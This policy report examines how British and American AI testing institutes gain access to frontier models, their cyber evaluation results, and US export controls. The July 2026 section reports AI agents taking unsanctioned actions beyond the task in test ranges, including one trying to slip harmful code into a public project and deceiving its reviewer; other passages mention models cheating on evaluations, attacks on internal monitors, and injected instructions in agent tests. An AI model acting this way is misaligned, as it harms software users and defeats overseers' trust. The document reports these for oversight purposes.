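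The UN panel has no obvious advantage in access to unpublished data. A General Assembly resolution cannot compel an American company to open its records, and the American government, which might have encouraged companies to cooperate, voted against the panel's appointment. The panel will have to rely on developers that choose to share internal test results or incident logs.

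## What has the UK learned through its agreements with American developers?

Britain's AISI has some of the access that the UN panel lacks. It has tested American models before their release and with filters off, and it has seen details of safeguards that developers don't publish. No British law entitles it to any of this, so it depends on promises that companies have made since 2023. Most of the published promises offer less access than AISI has had in practice.

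### The first promises

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Each agreed to let British officials test new models before release. No other government had such an agreement, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Officials had negotiated this wording but not the technical details, and did not yet know whether they would receive a model or only a link to one.

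The UK government asked for the models' weights, which would have let officials inspect the models more deeply than they could through a chat interface. The companies refused. They had spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft, and giving the weights to one government would have made it harder to refuse others. Officials soon found that a chat interface was enough for the tests they had in mind, and they dropped the request.

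The tests would therefore take place on the companies' servers, where company staff could watch them. Some researchers feared that a company might then adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour from the testers. TIME reports that, under a compromise, the companies would keep no logs of AISI's tests and individual testers would not have to identify themselves. AISI presumably has to trust the companies to honour this, since they control the servers.

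The British government described the companies' commitments in three different ways at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the most cautious description. In it, governments and companies, including Meta and xAI, "recognised the importance" of working together on tests and acknowledged that new models need rigorous assessment before and after release. No company agreed to hand over a model. The participants also gave governments a growing role in the outside testing of models "developed within their countries", which for OpenAI and Anthropic means the United States. Countries where a model is used but was not developed kept their right to protect their citizens.

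The UK government went further in its summary of the whole summit, writing that countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak welcomed an agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access". None of these passages identifies the companies that had promised early access, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* names Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic and dates their voluntary commitment to before the summit.

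### The tests of 2024

AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. The headline results in its *Fourth progress report* that May came from models that were already public, so readers could not yet tell what early access had added. AISI then worked with CAISI, at the time called the US AI Safety Institute, to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their launches. AISI published the evaluations in November and December 2024.

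By January 2025 AISI had tested sixteen models, at least three of them before launch. The third was Google's Gemini Ultra, and the public learned of that test only when TIME reported it. Two people with knowledge of the matter said the testers had found no significant new risks, so AISI probably withheld nothing alarming. But the case shows that AISI can test a model before release without other governments hearing about it.

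### What the memoranda contain

In 2025 the British government signed memoranda with three developers, and in 2026 AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft. The table lists the parts of the published texts that concern AISI's work.

| Company | Date | Work with AISI | Access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | Continued research on capabilities and security risks | Not mentioned |
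| OpenAI | July 2025 | Possible new programme for sharing technical information | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Joint research, exchange of information, "priority technical access" to frontier models | Not explicit |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Research on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Not mentioned |

The memoranda are mostly about subjects other than how the government learns about frontier AI. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is largely about using AI in public services, scientific research and the economy, and has one paragraph on AISI. According to Anthropic's announcement, the technology department later chose the company to help build and pilot an assistant for the government's website, GOV.UK, that will at first help people find work and training. That deal gives AISI no additional access to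 models.

In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides plan to look for uses of AI across government and ways to build data centres and other infrastructure. On security, the collaboration "may include" a new information-sharing programme, wording that commits OpenAI to very little. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* calls the arrangement non-committal and suggests that officials who come to depend on OpenAI's tools may be more inclined to favour the company in policy decisions.

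Google DeepMind made the firmest promise on access. AISI is to have priority technical access to the company's frontier models under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). The text doesn't define "priority", which could mean access before release. The memorandum runs for 36 months, while the other two have no stated term. It also gives British scientists priority access to some of Google DeepMind's research tools, but this shouldn't count as safety testing.

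*Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes the arrangement from Google DeepMind's side. The company had worked with AISI on testing since November 2023 and would now also share proprietary models, data and ideas for joint research. The three research areas listed are how to monitor a model's written reasoning, how AI affects its users emotionally, and how it affects the economy. The last two have less to do with whether a new model is dangerous.

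All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, so a company could stop cooperating without breaking the law. Each also says it does not affect later procurement decisions. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI mention existing partnerships with AISI but don't give the terms. Those partnerships probably explain why AISI has had better access than the memoranda suggest. For example, in November 2025 AISI published tests of a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, although Anthropic's memorandum doesn't promise early access.

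Press reports overstated at least one of these agreements. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* said that Microsoft, Google and xAI had agreed to let both CAISI and AISI test their models before deployment. But neither Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* nor AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* mentions access before release. Microsoft describes joint work on testing its frontier models and on research methods. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) describes early access for officials in Washington, so ITPro may have applied the American terms to Britain. Microsoft may still give AISI early access to models, as its 2023 commitment suggests.

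### How a test runs

None of the memoranda sets a date by which access must begin or a minimum time for testing. AISI may also receive an unfinished version of a model, as it did with Opus 4.5. Testing such a version gives officials more warning, but the released model may behave differently.

AISI has published more about its methods, especially in cyber security. Testers begin with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden data. They then use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent must chain many steps without help. The agents run inside virtual machines that separate them from the rest of AISI's systems. Testers repeat each task, typically five or ten times in the recent tests, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

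For these tests, AISI can also turn off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute can do this as a trusted testing partner, and that the configurations it tests are not commercially available. AISI tests the safeguards separately.

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards for joint testing, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Testers who know how the layers of safeguards fit together can attack each one and report which failed. The institutes used this knowledge to find vulnerabilities and help the companies fix them.

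AISI has since extended its testing beyond the safeguards that customers encounter. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacks on the monitors that frontier companies use internally. Readers of a system card have to rely on the company's own account of these monitors.

Companies have reason to allow this because government institutes have national security information that developers lack, as CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points out. Microsoft gives the same reason for its agreements. Companies get free expert help with problems such as weapons and state-backed hacking, which makes the arrangement more stable than its legal status suggests, at least while they value the help. The UK and US governments have also made the partnership between their institutes part of a wider technology agreement. Its aims, set out in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between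 the Government of the United States of America*, include a better understanding of the most advanced models and exchanges of staff.

AISI's ability to publish what it finds is less certain. None of the memoranda gives it an explicit right to do so, and OpenAI's 2025 rules restricted what outside testers could publish from pre-release testing. In January 2025 TIME reported that AISI often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them. AISI cited security and intellectual property, and both reasons are plausible. For example, a full account of a working attack on a safeguard would help anyone who wanted to repeat it. But withholding results also means that other governments see only part of what Britain learns.

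### What the cyber tests found

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 produced the clearest example of a result that most governments couldn't have obtained, because they had no access to the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025.

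The result on The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, matters more because real attacks require long sequences of actions. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

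AISI pointed out two limits on these figures. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so a real company with good security would be a harder target. But AISI also stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and the model was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker with more money could probably get further. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. This conclusion is narrower than Anthropic's own claim about the model, and more useful to an official deciding which organisations to warn first.

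In May AISI tested a newer version of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If two equally capable versions had nine successes between them, their scores would differ by at least three more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower results make a real improvement more likely, because no model had completed that range before. AISI was already building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

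These tests also help show whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes sceptics who noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its launch. AISI's tests partly support the sceptics, since GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of the ranges and Anthropic was therefore not the only company with the capability. But the tests also show that the capability was real. The absence of a catastrophe is poor evidence that the models are harmless, because defenders had been repairing their software and GPT-5.5 had safeguards.

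AISI has also used its results to estimate how fast AI is progressing. In May 2026 it reported that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone had been doubling every few months, that the doubling had become faster, and that recent models had exceeded even the earlier trends. A doubling time is more useful for planning than a single score, because a national cyber agency can compare it with the time that hospitals or councils need to replace old systems. But the estimate comes from what AISI calls a narrow set of tasks, and AISI found that the apparent rate of progress changes when agents are allowed more computing. An agency should therefore plan for rapid progress without relying on an exact doubling time.

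### The unsanctioned actions of July 2026

In a July comparison of two cyber ranges, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. Schwab and colleagues noted nineteen unsanctioned actions in ten of these runs. AISI attributed seventeen to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the person reviewing it. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

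The agents were trying to finish the task, and AISI had not told them to deceive anyone. A safeguard that looks for malicious users may therefore miss an agent that causes harm while doing a legitimate job. The count is not a good estimate of how often such behaviour occurs, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its targets were real.

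AISI's mistakes contributed to the misbehaviour. It had left internet access open without adequate controls and had no live monitoring designed for the test. Some instructions also wrongly led agents to believe they could not solve the task within its intended scope. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly, so the faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour. It began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI has promised tighter internet controls and live monitoring, and it planned an outside review by the testing group METR.

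AISI's account of the 2026 incidents exposes failures in a government body's own security. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products, but that is hard to reconcile with AISI's account. In October, AISI followed it with a detailed post on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

### Money, staff and independence

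AISI had £100 million in public funding by January 2025, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart, according to TIME. The money helped it recruit researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which few ministries could do. Its technical staff passed 30 in May 2024. AISI's organisation page still gave that number beside news from February 2026, so the number is probably out of date. By that month, the Alignment Project, AISI's grant programme for outside researchers, had raised £27 million, but some of this comes from other partners and none of it pays for AISI's own tests.

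AISI still depends on the companies it tests, despite its funding. TIME reports that after the 2023 dispute over weights, officials believed keeping the developers cooperative was far more important than confronting them. The government also wants the same companies to invest in Britain and improve its public services. A tester in this position may withhold or soften a finding without being asked. The Ada Lovelace Institute says that Britain, like most governments, has chosen not to create binding rules for advanced AI, so AISI cannot order a company to act on its findings.

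AISI publishes findings that developers would rather not see. In February 2026 it described an automated way to break through the safeguards of the best-defended systems. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September, less than four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These findings are better evidence of AISI's independence than the scores for Mythos Preview, because a company can use a frightening hacking score to advertise its product's capability but gains nothing from a report that its model cheats or deceives people.

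The concern about caution is therefore weaker than it was in early 2025, but outsiders can't settle it because they don't know how many findings AISI has kept back or how often a company has ignored one. AISI could answer part of the criticism without revealing dangerous details by publishing each year how many models it tested, how long it had with each, and how many of its recommendations the developers followed.

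Such a count would also show when access had shrunk, which can happen for reasons other than a developer's displeasure. The withholding of Claude Mythos 5.1 involved a request from the White House, so even a tester on excellent terms with Anthropic could lose early access to a model.

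## What changed for allies when the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI?

In June 2025 the Commerce Department changed the name of the US government's AI testing centre from the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI and gave it new instructions. Britain negotiated its own access to American models and has also worked with the centre since 2024. Most other allies had no similar access to the developers and depended more on what the centre published and on an international network of institutes that it helped to found.

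### What allies received in 2024

The British and American governments agreed a memorandum on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, explore staff exchanges, and share information from all their activities where national laws and contracts allowed. A developer could therefore let one institute test a model under a contract that kept the results from the other.

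In August the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST planned to give the companies feedback on safety "in close collaboration" with AISI, according to its *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Britain didn't need them to see Anthropic's models. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said at the time that AISI had already tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

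Britain gained a second set of tests on the same models. When the American and British institutes examined the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, each used its own tasks, and both gave the developers their findings before release. For o1, the American institute had help from the National Security Agency and other federal bodies that the British one could not have called on alone. The table compares the cyber results from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

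| New model | US institute: share of 40 public tasks solved | AISI: share of its apprentice-level tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% (best comparison model: 35%) | 36% (best comparison model: 29%) |
| o1 | 45% (best comparison model: 35%) | 36% (best comparison model: 46%) |

For both Claude and o1, one institute found the new model ahead of its rivals and the other found it behind. Chance or technical problems may explain some of the disagreement, since the gap the American institute found for Claude amounts to a single task, and the test version of o1 had trouble using tools. Still, a government with only one set of results would have been too confident in the ranking.

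Allies outside the partnership could read the published summaries and technical reports. The biology sections contained only American results because the UK's AISI chose not to publish its own, so these allies learned more about biology from the United States than from the UK.

### The instructions of June 2025

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out the centre's new duties. The table compares them with the institute's aims in its August 2024 announcement and in NIST's *FACT SHEET* of November 2024.

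| | US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Tests and guidelines to speed up safe innovation in the United States and around the world | Evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping commercial systems secure |
| Risks | A range of risks to national security and public safety | "Demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons; backdoors in adversaries' systems |
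| Developers | Voluntary agreements on access and research | Voluntary agreements; the industry's main contact in government |
| Other governments | Work with AISI on feedback; chair a network of institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments; secure American dominance of international AI standards |

Lutnick did not mention partner institutes in his statement, and he treated foreign governments mainly as possible sources of unwelcome regulation. This is awkward for the EU, which belongs to the network and regulates American developers. But the earlier institute also served American interests. In 2024, the Commerce Department hoped the network would prevent a patchwork of rules that could hamper innovation, and wanted to maintain American leadership in AI.

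MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* relayed an American advocacy group's view that the institute's core mission had continued under a new name. Later events mostly support this for Britain, whose own institute kept testing models with the American one. In July 2026, for example, the two compared a Chinese model with American ones.

### The network of institutes

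The US institute hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 and became its first chair. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They made information sharing a priority, but they have learned mostly about testing methods from their joint tests.

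American, British and Singaporean experts led the first exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its command of several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, so the members could test it without help from the US government or Meta.

After a second exercise in February 2025, the members published the results of a larger one, on AI agents, that July. Nine of the ten members took part, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does not list the United States among them. The results came out about six weeks after Lutnick's announcement, but planning must have begun earlier, so the United States may have been absent for another reason.

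Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models about 160 tasks in nine languages, with simulated tools such as file readers. Some tasks asked directly for something harmful, while others hid a malicious instruction in material the agent had to read. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the better model passed about 57% of the tasks in its best language and the other about 35%. In an earlier exercise based on conversations, the highest pass rate was about 99%. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison only suggests that safe behaviour is harder for agents. Two other models graded the results and disagreed with human reviewers on 23% and 28% of cases, usually because they were too lenient.

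Britain led the cyber security part, in which testers from AISI, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on public hacking tasks. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. The testers warned that this might not hold for stronger models, and AISI's later tests of Claude Mythos Preview supported their warning. What an institute learns about testing methods from a weak model can therefore mislead it when it later gets access to a strong one. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) notes that the exercise gave the AI Office practice. The office now supervises developers under EU law.

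The published report identifies the models only as A to F, so a ministry can't use the scores to decide which product to buy or worry about.

CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025, where they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States remained a member. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI promised to keep advocating for American interests in the network and to promote practices that reflect American values.

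Allies still benefit from American work on methods. Shortly before meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the members of NAAIMES completed their first guide, *Best Practice* (2026), which covers automated tests of language models. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide builds on guidance from NIST.

None of the network's announcements describes members exchanging results on unreleased models. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* shows that in February 2026 the members still had not agreed on what evaluators should share. Canada's institute later argued for as much openness as possible, except about dangerous material such as test data on biological weapons or working jailbreaks. That material may be what a security ministry would find most valuable. Members with close intelligence ties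 may tell each other more in private, but Kenya probably cannot count on that.

### More access and less stability

CAISI's own access grew in 2026. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated its earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST said that experts from across the US government take part and give feedback but, unlike in 2024, it did not mention AISI or any other ally. The omission may make little difference to Britain, because AISI deals directly with several of these companies, but other governments gained no stated right to the results.

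The centre's leadership has been less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, three months after his selection. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, so allied institutes have had no permanent director to plan with.

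CAISI also has little money. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press puts that at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, while Transformer in July put it closer to one-sixth. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law. The bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. A law would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not in itself require it to share anything with allies.

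In autumn 2026 the administration renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and brought it closer to the White House. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November based on two unnamed former officials, describes a looser arrangement in which the White House asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

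Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Even if the centre kept sharing its results, allies would then find it hard to tell a technical judgement from a political one.

Others think that being closer to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. Some evidence supports this view. Kratsios told Congress in July that CAISI would benefit from more resources, and a White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The centre had also lacked influence where it was. Transformer reports that it seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the export controls of June 2026, but that its work had little effect on the decision.

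So the move may well strengthen the centre within the US government. Allies would benefit if better-informed American officials warned them earlier about dangerous models, but the White House may also keep more of the findings secret. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration's recent appointments already point towards executive discretion and secrecy. By early November there were no reports of the extra money or of any new sharing with allies.

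### What allies can no longer read

The clearest loss for allies is the centre's public evaluations. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. Its sources were unnamed, but the Associated Press also found in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August. The results of the joint comparison with AISI in July still became public, so the halt did not cover everything CAISI took part in.

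Developers' own documents don't supply the findings that CAISI leaves unpublished. Transformer found that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none discovered by CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems privately, but the Japanese or Australian government cannot learn from findings that neither CAISI nor the developer publishes.

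Britain has lost less. Sources told Transformer in July that CAISI was still testing frontier models, and the 2024 memorandum technically remained in place. How much the two institutes tell each other is confidential. The memorandum makes sharing subject to contracts, and CAISI has since renegotiated its contracts with the developers. NIST didn't say in its announcement whether the new terms let CAISI pass results to AISI, so the institutes could be sharing less than before, or more, without the public knowing.

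Even Americans have struggled to find out how the current system works. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the administration's voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September 2026. The administration then withheld key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Foreign governments cannot rely on the public record to learn CAISI's terms for testing a model and have to ask American officials privately.

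## Can Washington decide what allied governments see?

The halt on CAISI's reports deprived allies of some American findings, but Washington can also keep allies from testing models themselves. It restricted access three times in 2026 and gave way in a fourth case, in October. Officials had the most control over models that developers had not yet released or offered only to approved customers. They had less control over models on general sale, because a June ban on foreign users ended up shutting out Americans too. Most of the public evidence concerns Britain, since its AISI had more access to lose than other foreign testers.

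| 2026 | Model | Reported US action | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and May | Claude Mythos Preview | Blocked some attempts to widen access | Tested it in April and a newer version in May |
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Imposed export controls on 12 June and lifted them by 30 June | Tested both before release |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | None known to have kept it from AISI | Tested it before release |
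| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models until US testing | Did not have it at release |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Withdrew the September request | Was testing it on 12 October |

The similar names have confused some reporters. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* dates the launch of Mythos 5 to April, but Mythos Preview launched in April and Mythos 5 in June. The difference matters because the export controls applied to Mythos 5, while the earlier dispute over Mythos Preview involved no publicly known export order.

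### Objections to sharing Mythos Preview

AISI had Mythos Preview in April, but most other governments and the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, had to wait. Quartz cites a Bloomberg report that Washington had blocked, on national security grounds, at least some of Anthropic's attempts to give more users access. It also cites a CNBC report that Anthropic considered US approval necessary before giving any foreign government access.

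Bloomberg reported that Anthropic wanted to expand access to the model and officials stopped it. This suggests that the need for Washington's agreement was not just a convenient reason for the company to avoid sharing a dangerous model widely. But both reports are second-hand, and neither shows which governments would have received the model without the objections.

Allies may also have struggled to find out whom to persuade. In May, the outside commentator thezvi wrote in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the Commerce Department was deciding who could have Mythos while it fought the intelligence and national security agencies over who should be in charge. If he was right, an ally could have won over one part of the administration and still been refused by another.

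### The export controls of June

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could have Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It cited national security, after American officials learned of a jailbreak. A member of the House of Lords said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The Commerce Department controls such exports mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and can require a licence for a particular product. American export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A ban can therefore apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco as well as to a ministry in London. The Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika, citing a Financial Times report, says that the June restrictions covered foreign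 employees of American AI companies.

Anthropic had no way to shut out only foreigners, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. The shutdown lasted about eighteen days.

Britain kept what it had already learned from the models, but the controls made it harder to find out what happened next. On 16 June a minister told the Lords that AISI had tested both models before release, and that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators. Another peer asked whether Anthropic was fixing the jailbreak and whether Washington would lift the controls once the jailbreak was fixed. The minister replied that the government was in touch with the Americans, but that it was not for her to discuss their export decisions.

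Ingham (2026) reported on 15 June, in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*, that Downing Street was meanwhile lobbying the White House for a British exemption. No exemption had become public by 30 June, when Anthropic announced that the US government had lifted the controls. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Fable 5 could return to general release, but Mythos 5 returned only to a limited group of approved American organisations. Anthropic was to work with the government on extending access under a programme for trusted partners.

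AISI seems to have been among the first foreign organisations to get Mythos 5 back. By 25 July, less than four weeks after the controls ended, it was running the model with the developer's cyber filters off. Washington presumably agreed to this, although the terms are not public.

To have the controls lifted, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government wider early access, according to ITPro. The tighter safeguards dealt with the jailbreak, but the early access matters more to allies because it let American officials see Anthropic's next models sooner and so gave them a better opportunity to ask that others wait.

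Many security professionals thought the controls were a mistake. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* describes an open letter to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director with 42 signatories, including executives and researchers at Sophos, Adobe and NVIDIA. They accepted that the models could find flaws and write working attacks. But they argued that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 had comparable abilities, so a ban would take a tool from defenders while attackers could still use similar ones. AISI's earlier results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview give the comparison some support.

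One signatory, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, had read the research paper that prompted the controls. The researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. After Fable 5 refused a request for a security review, they asked the models to fix the code and, through several manual steps, turned the answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argued that these were defensive requests and that Anthropic could not block them without making the models worse at repairing software. She said she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. Anthropic had given her the paper and asked for her assessment, so her account is well informed but not fully independent.

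### Britain's assessment of what it could lose

The shutdown led the British government to study its own exposure. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to advanced American models. According to Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, the business department had to estimate the economic damage if Britain could not get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials also wanted to know how losing access would affect cyber security, and expected to finish the assessment within weeks. A government source told the newspaper that even a few weeks without a new model would hurt, because businesses start planning how to use one as soon as it appears.

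The assessment was mainly about losing the ability to buy a model, which would leave a bank behind its competitors. A government that cannot test a model may not know what attackers will soon be able to do. Britain could lose either kind of access without losing the other.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, found the June episode somewhat encouraging because Anthropic could not exclude foreigners without withdrawing Fable 5 completely. A ban like that also hurts the United States, which makes it harder to repeat. He also warned that Washington could use access to AI as leverage.

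Martin's reassurance holds for a model that anyone can buy, but not for one that the developer gives only to customers it has checked, because the developer can leave foreigners off the list. The models whose capabilities worry governments most are likely to be restricted in this way.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to American organisations only. AISI did not receive it for testing before release. According to ITPro, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out, but that is hard to verify because AISI does not announce every test.

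British testers could still use Fable 5.1, the publicly sold version of the same model, but they needed Mythos 5.1 to measure the model's full capability in biology and cyber security.

Anthropic's announcement gave no clear reason for the restriction. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company wrote it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible". This shows that Washington had a part in deciding who would get access next, but not that it had asked for AISI's exclusion.

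AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the gap later that month in a letter to the Commons committee on business and trade. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a passage in which AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of release that no organisation outside the US had the model. De Zoete also wrote that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

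On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) identifies Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The White House did not reply to either outlet, and both companies declined to comment.

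The evidence for the claims about September varies a good deal in strength.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| No organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1 at release | Anthropic and AISI, on the record |
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | AISI's director and the Cabinet Office, on the record |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models | Two unnamed sources and an unnamed British official |
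| The request was the reason AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 | Suspicion among some British officials; no confirmation |
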